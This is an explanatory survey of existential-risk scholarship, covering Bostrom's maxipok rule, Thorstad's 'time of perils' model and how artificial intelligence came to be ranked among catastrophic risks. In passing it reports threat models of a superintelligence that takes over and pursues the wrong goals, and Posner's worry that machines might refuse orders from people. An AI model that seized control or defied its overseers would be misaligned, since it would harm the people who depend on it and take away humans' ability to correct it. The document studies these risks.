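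In both papers, Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. In 2013 he defends the rule by arguing that people have only a limited amount of altruism and should not "fritter it away" on projects that feel good but achieve little. This argument is sensible if reducing existential risk does many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives, so it depends on the calculation above.

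### A rocket in flight

Bostrom thought society should aim for a sustainable trajectory rather than the sustainable state that environmentalists often want, one that can continue indefinitely. He compared humanity to a rocket, which is stable on the launch pad and in space but not in between. A rocket that burned just enough fuel to hover in midair would crash when the fuel ran out, so it should burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

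Bostrom thought humanity needed technology, insight and worldwide coordination, but that gaining them in the wrong order might be fatal, so he did not advise developing every technology as quickly as possible. He pictured discovery as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that almost anyone could use to cause immense harm and that nobody could defend against. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had not required rare and expensive material.

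The rocket comparison assumes that humanity has already left the ground and cannot land. People who would be content with a simpler society need not accept that assumption. Rocket engineers also know where they are going and roughly how much fuel they need, whereas Bostrom admitted that the problem of minimising existential risk "has no known solution".

His other argument for aiming at maturity was that we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, we might choose one that only looked good. It would be safer to leave the choice to wiser and more capable descendants, which requires humanity to survive long enough to have them.

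Bostrom was also more cautious about government power than he had been in 2002, when he defended preemptive strikes. He warned that governments could use speculative risks to justify "self-serving aggressive action", oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk. Like Caplan, he saw that surveillance strong enough to stop anyone from using an extremely destructive technology might also help a repressive regime stay in power permanently.

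### Beckstead on the far future

Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a philosophy thesis completed at Rutgers University in May, that from a global perspective, what matters most is how we affect the general path our descendants follow over millions of years or longer. Preventing extinction is only one way to do this. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, a post from the same month, he agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential was extremely important, but denied that this singled out existential risk. If survival were almost certain, making the whole future 1% better would be worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Beckstead was a friendly critic. He had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute, according to MIRI's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance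 of the Far Future* (2013). *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) lists his thesis and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as precedents.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If 10^52 lives are at stake, a project with one chance in 10^40 of preventing extinction would save a trillion lives on average. By that measure, it would be a better use of money than a vaccination programme that was certain to save a million children. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 10^40 from one in 10^50, or from no chance at all, so anyone who could invent a way for their project to prevent extinction could use this reasoning to claim funding.

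By the same numbers, the effect on existential risk also outweighs other considerations in decisions that seem unrelated to extinction. Bostrom wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, which could be good or bad, than for the lives themselves. Even with only 10^16 future lives, saving a billion people would do no good overall if it raised the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Nobody could measure such a change or even know its direction, so a person who followed the calculation strictly would have little idea whether to save the billion people.

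Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems, but did not discuss them. Beckstead acknowledged that accepting his argument means preferring a long shot to a high probability of doing something very good, and that this can seem irrational in extreme cases.

It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose you can certainly save a million lives, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving a billion instead. That looks like a good trade. Each later offer also multiplies the number of lives by 1,000 and reduces your chance of success by 1% of its current value. After accepting 1,400 trades, you have less than one chance in a million of saving anybody. But if you stop at some point, you are refusing to give up 1% of your chance in order to save 1,000 times as many lives.

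One way to stop is to say there is a limit to how good the future can be. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi find such a limit intuitive, but point out that it would make the value of what we do today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on distant planets. Without a matching limit on how bad the future could be, even a tiny chance of vast suffering might make humanity's survival bad on average.

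The more practical reply is that the chances need not be tiny. If the risk this century is 10% or more, a large international effort might lower it by a tenth of a percentage point. In a world of seven billion people, that would save seven million lives on average, without counting future generations. This supports spending far more than governments did in 2013, but not Bostrom's stronger claim that even the slightest reduction outweighs any ordinary good.

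### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's calculation assumes that people who avoid disaster now will enjoy the whole future. Thorstad questioned this assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), using a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*.

Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

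*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If *r* is 20%, this is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or only four centuries' worth of value. If *r* is 0.1%, it is 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, so the future is worth

*v*(1 − *r* + *fr*) ÷ *r*

The gain is *fr* × *v* ÷ *r*, which simplifies to *f* × *v*. If the risk is 20% per century, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*. If it is 2%, halving it also adds 0.5*v*. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value.

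This makes an enormous difference to Bostrom's most conservative estimate, in which a billion people live in each century. He valued a one-in-100-million cut in risk at 100 million lives. If the cut affects only this century and the risk is 20% in every century, its value is

0.00000001 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives

Bostrom's figure is two million times larger because he assumes that the survivors will have ten million centuries ahead of them instead of an average of five. According to a summary of Thorstad's later work on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, he argues that leading models inflate the value of prevention by many orders of magnitude.

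Thorstad also considered futures that get better over time. If the second century is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If the risk is only 0.2% per century, cutting it by a tenth is worth 49,950 times as much as the present century, so people who are optimistic about the risk have more reason to reduce it than pessimists do.

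Growth could also be much faster. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that computers around a single star might support 10^25 minds. Suppose humanity built such computers around the Sun after ten more centuries, and the existential risk was 20% in every century, before and after. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would raise the chance of getting that far from about 10.7% to 11%, and would add about 10^23 lives on average. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds can therefore still conclude that reducing the risk has astronomical value, even if the risk never falls. Without that estimate, the conclusion depends much more on whether the risk will fall.

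Sagan thought the risk would fall, and called the present a "time of perils" that some civilisations survive. The table assumes that the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls. It shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, in centuries of present value.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
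| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short and the safety afterwards almost complete. Thorstad compared two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time that is left.

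Bostrom's rocket is an example of the first case, and his reasons for thinking subsequent ruination unlikely are also reasons to expect the risk to fall. Thorstad was not persuaded by the general hope that humanity will become wiser. If all countries acted as one, for example, their leaders would care about the whole world's population instead of just their own citizens. For the largest countries, that would multiply the number of people their leaders had reason to protect by at most twenty, which is far too little to produce the safety in the bottom row.

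He thought the best argument was Aschenbrenner's, that richer societies will spend more on protection. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who give high estimates mostly fear new technology. The model also shows what happens if societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but they will probably spend less because safety is a global public good.

Thorstad deliberately left out the possibility that the risk might fall because artificial intelligence puts civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the other dangers. He thought it raised too many questions to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, since Bostrom relied on superintelligence for much of the protection he expected. But Thorstad's challenge is still fair. If technology makes this century dangerous, people who expect astronomical benefits from surviving it need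 to explain why much more powerful technology will make later centuries safe.

### The dispute over maxipok in 2026

Even if humanity will one day be safe, maxipok may be the wrong rule. MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine that small terrorist groups can make weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. If the value of a good future is 1, the expected value is

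without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Maxipok recommends the government because 5% is not a "drastic" loss, although the future is worth more on average without it.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok works only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, an assumption they call "Dichotomy". Bostrom had similarly written, in a 2013 reply to Beckstead, that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if the likely futures varied continuously from bad to good, but he suggested that many fairly good civilisations would move towards the best path over time.

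MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. A dictator who lived forever might never learn what was good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups might also divide up the stars, with some using their share well and others wasting it, so the future could end up anywhere between worthless and ideal. They think such arrangements could become permanent this century, perhaps because advanced artificial intelligence would enforce them. They therefore think people should try to improve these arrangements as well as prevent disasters. Forethought also published a shorter version, *Against Maxipok*.

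A defender of maxipok, commenting on the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, argued that most permanent arrangements whose effects we can predict would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. The commenter concluded that these arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. The commenter accepted that there were exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that used it well and one that did not.

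That example is a problem for maxipok. Losing half of everything humanity could achieve would be an astronomical loss by Bostrom's own numbers, but the rule gives it no weight unless it counts as "drastic", and Bostrom never said how large a drastic loss had to be. Maxipok would leave out huge losses if he set the threshold high, but if he set it low, nearly any lasting mistake would be an existential catastrophe, and the rule would amount to Beckstead's advice to improve the long-term future in whatever way works best.

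Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future already seem to be moving in that direction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) described a shift over the previous few years towards other risks from artificial intelligence. She suggested people might have become more hopeful about making AI safe, or more worried about how fast AI was developing and about American politics. But she thought the shift might also have social causes, and was unsure how much it should change her own views.

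## Where artificial intelligence ranked in the early catalogues

In the field's early catalogues, artificial intelligence was one danger among many, and it seldom came first.

| Work | Date | Place of AI | What decided the place | What came above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, bangs | 2002 | Fourth of 11 | His rough judgement of the probability of extinction | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, shutdown of a simulation |
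| Bostrom, shrieks | 2002 | Second of 4, and part of the third | His rough judgement of probability | Takeover by an uploaded mind |
| Rees, *Our Final Century* | 2003 | Mentioned, but no chapter of its own | The author's emphasis | Biotechnology above all |
| Posner, *Catastrophe* | 2004 | Discussed, but not one of the four main cases | The author's choice of cases to analyse | Asteroids, accelerators, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism |
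| Bostrom and Ćirković | 2008 | One of 22 chapters, under unintended consequences | The editors' choice of subjects | No ranking |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, a million dead | 2008 | Seventh of 8 | Median guess for the period to 2100 | Everything except nanotechnology accidents |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, a billion dead | 2008 | Joint fifth of 8 | Median guess | All wars, nuclear wars, engineered pandemics, nanotechnological weapons |
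| Sandberg and Bostrom, extinction | 2008 | Joint first of 8 | Median guess | Nothing (nanotechnological weapons tied) |

These rankings don't form a trend, because they measure different things. A high place in Bostrom's list means that one philosopher thought a disaster fairly probable, while a long chapter may only mean that there was a lot to say. In Bostrom's paper, asteroids are tenth among the bangs and superintelligence is fourth, yet asteroids get nearly twice as many words. The 2008 volume has a chapter on huge volcanic eruptions and another on exploding stars and solar flares, all of which Bostrom had left off his 2002 list because they seemed too unlikely to end humanity. The volume also covered smaller catastrophes, so including them was not inconsistent, but it means that a count of chapters reveals little about probability.

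### Fourth place in 2002

AI mattered more in Bostrom's paper than the fourth place of "badly programmed superintelligence" suggests. Among the shrieks, the paper also lists "flawed superintelligence", which takes over and pursues the wrong goals without necessarily killing everyone. A superintelligence that obeyed a small group could also produce the next shriek, a repressive world government, and machine minds also appear in the whimper about evolution.

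Bostrom ranked the dangers within each class but never added up the entries for each technology. As an invented example that fits his order, suppose the chance of extinction is 5% from the misuse of nanotechnology, 1% from a nanotechnology accident and 4% from superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a further 3% chance of causing a shriek. Nanotechnology would then lead the list of bangs, but the total would be 7% for AI and 6% for nanotechnology.

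It is also unclear how to classify a superintelligence that kills every human. A bang is the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, but the superintelligence would itself be an intelligence from Earth. Bostrom evidently meant to count this as a bang. Someone who took the definition literally might move the whole entry to another class, which would remove AI from the list of bangs even though the danger would be the same.

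The ranking also depends on which technology arrives first. Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of killing everyone when they arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, it has a 20% chance of ending humanity, and superintelligence has only a 16% chance, because there is a 20% chance that no one is left when it arrives. If superintelligence comes first, the figures are reversed. Bostrom listed the order of arrival among the things needed to estimate the total risk, but did not say which order he expected.

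### How much room Rees and Posner gave it

Rees writes in the prologue, which eCampus reproduces, that "we may even one day be threatened" by runaway nanomachines or superintelligent computers. In the heading to the first chapter, he adds that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". But none of the chapter titles mentions AI, while asteroids, environmental damage and the new forms of terror and error have their own chapters.

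When Rees summarised the book for a newspaper that April, he kept the prologue's warnings about engineered viruses and mind-altering drugs but dropped the clause about nanomachines and computers. He told Vision that information technology was "benign" because it could improve people's lives without using more raw materials. He meant ordinary computing, but he did not mention intelligent machines as a threat.

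Turney described the dangers of biotechnology, which alarmed Rees most, as "closer to reality" than the others. AI also fits badly with the book's main argument, which is about what a lone fanatic or careless technician could do with a powerful tool. A superintelligent machine would be dangerous because of its own goals, even if nobody meant any harm.

How much attention Posner gave to AI is more disputed. Peter complained in January 2005 that Posner's book "gave little attention to the risks of AI", and guessed that Posner saw AI as an engineering problem that better laws would not solve. But MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post from the institute where Yudkowsky worked, says he discussed the subject "at some length". Both accounts can be right, because Posner wrote about intelligent machines but left them out of his calculations.

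Posner did not dismiss the danger in the passages that MIRI quotes. He thought robots with more than human intelligence might arrive within decades, and that people might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He saw that a robot could be destructive without being conscious, and he agreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a computer that reached human intelligence would quickly go far beyond it. Kurzweil seems to have been the only writer on the subject whose work Posner knew, so he would have reached these views without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a stupider species, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that a machine with almost any goal would try to acquire the resources people need to live.

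The publisher's promotional description of Posner's book, as given by Labyrinth Books, ends a list of possible extinction events with "even conquest by superintelligent robots". According to Parson, Posner himself set the robots aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, though he gave a detailed and affectionate account of the film *The Matrix*.

By Posner's own method, a delay of a few decades was a weak reason to stop there. At the 3% discount rate he used for the collider, a loss 50 years away still counts for 23% of the same loss today. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which discounts to about $137 trillion. Government spending of $1 million a year on making AI safe would have equalled the expected loss at a probability of 1 in 137 million. A higher probability would have been a reason to spend more, if there was anything useful to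 spend it on. In 2004 there was serious doubt that there was, and that doubt may explain Posner's choice better than the reason he gave.

### Reading the survey's AI figures

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) ranked AI no higher than nanotechnology. It gave each one chapter, with AI under unintended consequences and nanotechnology under hostile acts. AI's placement fit Yudkowsky's argument that a disaster can happen without anyone intending it, but left less room for Bostrom's 2002 worry about a small ruling group.

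The survey at the launch conference is the only one of these early sources that includes a number for AI. Respondents put AI near the bottom for a million deaths but level with nanotechnological weapons at the top for extinction. Its rank changes because the AI figures fall much less than the others as the death toll rises. The table below divides each median in Sandberg and Bostrom by the median for the next smaller disaster.

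| Hazard | Chance of a billion deaths ÷ chance of a million | Chance of extinction ÷ chance of a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 50% | 100% |
| Nanotechnological weapons | 40% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 33% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 33% | 10% |

For an engineered pandemic, the median estimates fall from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction, while for AI both are 5%. Respondents may well have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. A disease stops when it runs out of people it can reach and infect, but a superintelligence with a reason to remove people could look for the survivors. This reasoning would apply only above a billion deaths, because the median estimate for a million deaths from AI was 10%, twice as high.

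The medians can't establish that anyone thought this way about AI in general. Imagine five respondents who answer as follows.

| Respondent | At least a billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% |
| B | 4% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 5% |
| D | 30% | 6% |
| E | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Average** | **18.2%** | **4.3%** |

The medians are equal, as in the real survey, but only C thinks that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill the rest. The other four think there would probably be survivors. The averages suggest the same, since the average for extinction is less than a quarter of the average for a billion deaths.

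Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could distort the comparison further. If A and B had skipped the question about extinction because the chance seemed negligible, the median of the other three answers would be 6%. Extinction would then look more likely than a billion deaths, which is impossible because extinction would kill more than six billion people. People also tend to guess in round numbers, so someone whose real estimates were 6% and 4% might have written 5% for both.

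A better survey would have asked directly how likely it is that nobody would survive if a superintelligent machine killed a billion people. Without that question, one would need to see each person's answers side by side.

The tie for first place also depends on how the survey divided up the hazards. It had separate questions about nanotechnological weapons and nanotechnology accidents, but only one about AI. If the two nanotechnology risks are independent, their medians of 5% and 0.5% combine to about 5.5%, which would put nanotechnology slightly ahead of AI. That difference is too small to mean anything in a survey this informal.

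Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to get the technologies into the right hands and use them against other catastrophes. Some respondents had evidently accepted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case for AI as a protection, or had reached the same view independently.

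### Why nanotechnology ranked so high

In 1996, Leslie had worried more about computers than about nanotechnology. Joy's essay probably helped to move nanotechnology ahead of AI. According to the Mail & Guardian, people had treated the idea of machines cleverer than us as little more than wine-bar conversation until the essay appeared. But the essay also warned about nanotechnology, and a year later Bostrom presented his own list to an audience with a special interest in nanotechnology.

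Bostrom also gave reasons for putting nanotechnology first. Besides eating the biosphere, replicators might poison it, burn it or block out the sun, and governments could blunder into using them even if no terrorist did. He cited work suggesting that nanotechnology would be less stable than nuclear weapons, because each country would have a strong reason to keep building more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. A defence against terrorists would not solve either problem.

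All this depended on a machine that did not exist, and Park had already dismissed the risk of grey goo in a review for Issues in Science and Technology. Posner claimed that somebody had already built "primitive nanotech assemblers", but Peter found nothing in the book to support this.

Later estimates seem to show a collapse. In a database of published estimates last updated in May 2020, Aird, who compiled it in connection with work at Convergence Analysis, lists these figures:

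| Hazard | Oxford survey, 2008 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | About 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents | 0.01% | No separate figure |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | About 0.1% |

Ord's list is the clearer sign that concern about nanotechnology declined, because it includes nanotechnology as only one of several "other anthropogenic risks" that together come to about 2%. The 2015 figure is weaker evidence. It is 500 times lower than the survey's figure for nanotechnology weapons, but Pamlin and Armstrong gave very low numbers for almost everything except AI. Their figure for nuclear war, which was still a leading worry, is 200 times lower than the survey's and is also lower than their own figure for nanotechnology. The three columns also cover slightly different outcomes and periods.

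The simplest explanation, though the numbers don't establish it, is that nobody built the replicators while biologists kept getting better at modifying viruses. Engineered diseases raise many of the same fears, since they copy themselves and need no rare materials, and the mousepox accident had already shown that researchers could make a virus deadlier without meaning to. People worried about small groups with terrible weapons no longer needed nanotechnology as an example.

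Some of the risk once counted under nanotechnology may also have come to be counted under AI. The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario are as deadly as those in Bostrom's first bang, but anyone who classifies disasters by cause will list Yudkowsky's under AI. If people came to think that only a superintelligence could build such machines, nanotechnology would have lost its place in the rankings even though they feared the machines as much as before.

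### Why AI rose

By 2013 AI had a growing literature of its own. Yudkowsky's institute had followed his 2008 chapter with further papers, and his debate with Hanson had come out as a book. These writers' argument for worrying about AI applied to any machine that was clever enough and had the wrong goals, whatever its design. Nanotechnology, by contrast, looked much less frightening if replicators proved impractical. AI was also relevant to people who studied other hazards, because a friendly superintelligence might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

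AI's rise owed little to any danger from existing machines. No chatbot in 2013 could write a competent essay or program a computer, and the 2008 survey had put AI level with nanotechnology. A few committed people had written most of the literature, so its growth is better evidence of their interest than of a change in expert opinion. Rees is a more independent witness, because he had paid AI so little attention in 2003. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he wrote that concerns about advanced AI were "rising on the agenda—and rightly". He thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about how soon machines would overtake people, not whether they would.

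By 2020 AI ranked first on Ord's list, with a risk of about 10% over the next century, ahead of engineered pandemics at about 3% and nuclear war and climate change at about 0.1% each. Aird warns that such estimates are not very independent, since many of the people who made them had read or talked to one another. The estimates also vary enormously. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, put the risk from one kind of AI disaster at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure for AI. But Fodor put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at only 0.0002%, so he and Ord agreed that AI was the greater risk of the two. The shift that Hutchinson described in 2026, towards other risks from AI, suggests that AI was still central to longtermists' concerns.

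## How the press and scholars received the new field

Until 2008, most journalists who wrote about these dangers were reviewing a single book. The Oxford conference let them report on the field as a whole, and their accounts differed greatly.

### The conference in the news

CNN published its article on 15 July, two days before the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference opened. The conference's list of press coverage gives the headline as "Scientists: Humans and machines will merge in future". The article mentions nuclear terrorism and asteroids, and quotes Bostrom's warning that a mistake with superintelligent machines could mean human extinction. But most of the text, in the copy that blademaster posted on a gaming forum, is about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to upload their minds to the internet by the 2030s. IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008) called the piece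 "extraordinarily warm", though its warmth was mainly towards transhumanism. Readers on the forum replied with a picture of the Terminator and a complaint about the flying vehicles that experts had once promised.

In *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, a short item for the science broadcaster EarthSky, Bostrom told Patterson (2008) that the leading dangers for the near future included nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic collapse. He named a "planet-eating space goat" when asked for the least likely catastrophe.

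Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the magazine Reason, filed three reports from Oxford. In each, he disclosed that the Future of Humanity Institute had paid for his travel and said it had set no conditions on his reporting. In *TEOTWAWKI!* ("the end of the world as we know it"), he introduced the conference with Hindu, Maya and Christian predictions of the end and put "secular catastrophists" beside them. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, he made fun of Tickell's keynote lecture. Tickell had imagined a pleasant world in 2100 with only 2.5 billion people, and Bailey pointed out that this was the population in 1950, when Tickell was 20.

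Bailey's last report, *The End of Humanity*, published in Reason, was more serious. Most of it covered nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, and he wrote that the speakers thought only the last two could cause extinction. He explained Yudkowsky's argument carefully but called his request for more research on friendly AI "somewhat self-serving".

Michael Brooks gave a much more cheerful account of the conference in New Scientist. His article, dated 23 July, was headlined "The end of the world is not nigh", though Sir Frederick (2008) reposted it to an online newsgroup as *Bad News*. Brooks wrote that "we may never have been safer". His best evidence came from Ali Nouri, a biosecurity researcher at Princeton, who thought an attack with an artificial virus was becoming less likely because biotechnology was increasingly centralised. Anyone in the United States who tried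 to order Ebola without a licence would be reported to the authorities. If Nouri was right, Rees's fear of amateurs with home-made diseases was exaggerated.

Other speakers sound less reassuring in Bailey's report or in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference abstracts.

| Speaker | In New Scientist | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Cirincione | The threat of nuclear war is at its lowest for 15 years | The prospects for *solving* the problem are the best for almost 15 years (abstract) |
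| William Potter and Gary Ackerman | Nuclear terrorism is "urgent but manageable" | One expert puts the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at 50% (Reason) |
| John Oxford | Governments are well prepared for the worst influenza outbreak | Are we ready for "the most vicious virus known to us"? (abstract) |

The speakers may have said all of these things, since a person can think a danger is both serious and shrinking. Oxford told the meeting that people could now "stop an outbreak for the first time in history", but his confidence did not last. Within a year, a new strain of influenza had spread around the world.

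The survey taken at the conference helps explain Brooks's optimism. Participants' median guesses for nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and both kinds of pandemic combine to give roughly a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while those for AI and nanotechnology give about 10%. Brooks wrote that the threats from AI and nanotechnology were "unquantifiable", so his good news concerned the smaller part of the extinction risk that participants estimated.

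Other newspapers treated the subject lightly or briefly. The headline of Stephen McGinty's article of 24 July mentioned the credit crunch, crime and terrorism, and ended "but it isn't the end of the world". Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) only quoted Bostrom's view that people should neither ignore such risks nor indulge in "gloomy despondency".

### From Oxford to Cambridge

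In March 2012 Andersen (2012) published a long interview with Bostrom in The Atlantic. He asked the questions a sceptical reader would, including why unlikely future disasters should come before present suffering and what lay behind the estimate of a 10% to 20% risk this century. Bostrom said the estimate rested on "the sense that humans are developing these very potent capabilities", which confirms that it was a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

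In the near term, Bostrom worried most about biotechnology. Anyone could already download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 influenza, and machines that turn such sequences into real DNA were improving. He expected AI to become a major danger in the longer run. To show how much had depended on luck, he asked what would have happened if people could make a nuclear weapon by baking sand in a microwave oven. The interview format suited him because he could explain an argument in several steps instead of supplying one alarming sentence. An unimpressed blogger who reposted the interview added "Duh!" after the opening lines and thought professors must live in ivory towers if they considered this news.

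Later that year Rees set up what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *Waiting for the end of the world*, a New Statesman column, Brooks (2012) joked that if the Maya were right about December 2012, the university had left it "awfully late in the day". He called Rees a "noted doom-monger" and listed an engineered plague, nuclear war and a robot uprising among Rees's worries.

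The centre was a better sign of acceptance than any newspaper article because it gave the subject a home at a second leading university, with the support of Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. But Rees had been giving the same warnings since 2003 and had written the foreword to the Oxford volume, so his support did not show that the field had persuaded an outsider. The university could also host the centre without accepting the field's conclusions.

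Some journalists soon went further. Labaree (2014), in *Our science-fiction apocalypse*, told readers that for the long-term survival of the species, global war and global warming might be "relatively small potatoes". The article is friendlier than Brooks's column, but Labaree repeated the field's ranking of the dangers and Brooks laughed at it, and neither tested it.

### Dung flies and dung beetles

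In 2002, Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work "on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks", but he gave no figures. In 2013, he supported the point with a bar chart based on searches he ran in August 2012 of Scopus, a database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He printed no exact totals, but Schuster and Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, read the chart as showing 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. They ran similar searches in 2020, and also tried JSTOR, a database that covers mainly the humanities and social sciences.

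| Search term | Scopus, 2012 | Scopus, 2020 | JSTOR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung beetles | About 900 | 2,103 | – |
| Human extinction | Fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | – | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | – | 138,280 | 134,089 |

The number of papers on human extinction in Scopus more than doubled in under eight years, but the number on dung beetles also more than doubled, so the gap between the two stayed about the same.

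The JSTOR figure probably doesn't refute Bostrom, though it appears to. Taken at face value, it would mean that half of all works on extinction were about human extinction. More likely, the search also found texts in which the words "human" and "extinction" appeared separately.

Bostrom's own count has a similar weakness, because it measures how many people use a phrase. Someone who studies nuclear winter or asteroid deflection may never write "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledged in a note that much research bears on particular risks, but said that work on existential risk as such was rare, and gave four examples by Leslie, Matheny, the writer Willard Wells and himself. The chart supports this narrower claim fairly well. It does not show how many papers the subject needs, since biologists can observe thousands of species of dung beetle, while researchers have no case of human extinction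 to study.

Schuster and Woods saw a worse problem in the choice of phrase. They argued that Bostrom complained of neglect while he and his colleagues ignored a large body of research on how genocides happen and how people have tried to prevent them. This is a fair criticism of work on why people try to destroy whole populations, but the genocide research would be less useful for studying risks such as asteroid impacts.

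Dave Frame, the climate researcher who spoke at the 2008 conference, seemed to contradict Bostrom. According to New Scientist, he said that scientists had disproportionately large incentives to study catastrophes instead of likelier but less dramatic outcomes, because spectacular work attracted money, publication and attention from policymakers. Both men could be right, because a climate scientist may do well by studying the worst case in an established subject, while someone who wants to compare that case with a pandemic or a hostile machine has no department to work in.

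Citations are another, rough sign of academic interest. A list of works that cite Bostrom's 2013 paper includes research on asteroids, population policy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Critics also cite papers, so the list shows that people were reading Bostrom's paper but not that they agreed with it.

### The comparison with religious prophecy

The main scholarly objection of the period was that the new field was old apocalyptic thinking in scientific language. Two speakers, James Hughes and Steve Rayner, raised it at the conference. Hughes was a bioethicist who ran IEET, the think tank that Bostrom chaired, and Rayner directed an Oxford institute that co-sponsored the meeting.

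Hughes spoke about millennialism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon sweep away the present order and bring in a better one. In the abstract of his talk, he said it is found in every culture and has four typical biases: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism and messianism. He thought secular hopes and fears about technology showed the same psychology. He gave no examples in the abstract, but Kurzweil's timetable for uploading looks like excessive optimism, and fatalism might describe the claim that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. The idea that a small group must build the friendly machine that saves everybody seems somewhat messianic.

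Hughes described these biases to help people separate sound assessments of new technology from "psycho-cultural baggage", not to discredit the field. Bostrom and Cirkovic included a chapter by him on the subject.

Rayner's argument was more about society than psychology. He wanted to know what social conditions make prophecies of doom believable. Such prophecies, he wrote in his abstract, typically involve a force beyond human control, such as gods, ancestors or nature. They also include a moral demand, either to reform before it is too late or to build an ideal society after the old one has gone. He found the same features in modern warnings presented as scientific. His cases included medieval sects, far-left groups, environmentalists and the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose followers expected spirits or ancestors to bring them manufactured goods.

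Parts of Bostrom's work fit Rayner's description well. Superintelligence is a force beyond human control, and posthumanity is an ideal state that people may reach if they behave wisely now. Asteroids fit badly because human behavior doesn't cause them. Rayner's modern examples were political and environmental, so he may not have had intelligent machines in mind.

Journalists made the comparison more crudely. Bailey and Brooks both mentioned the Maya calendar. In 2013 the physicist Tony Rothman, writing for Project Syndicate, grouped fears about the Large Hadron Collider with the Maya prophecy and called the people who had held those fears "latter-day Nostradamuses".

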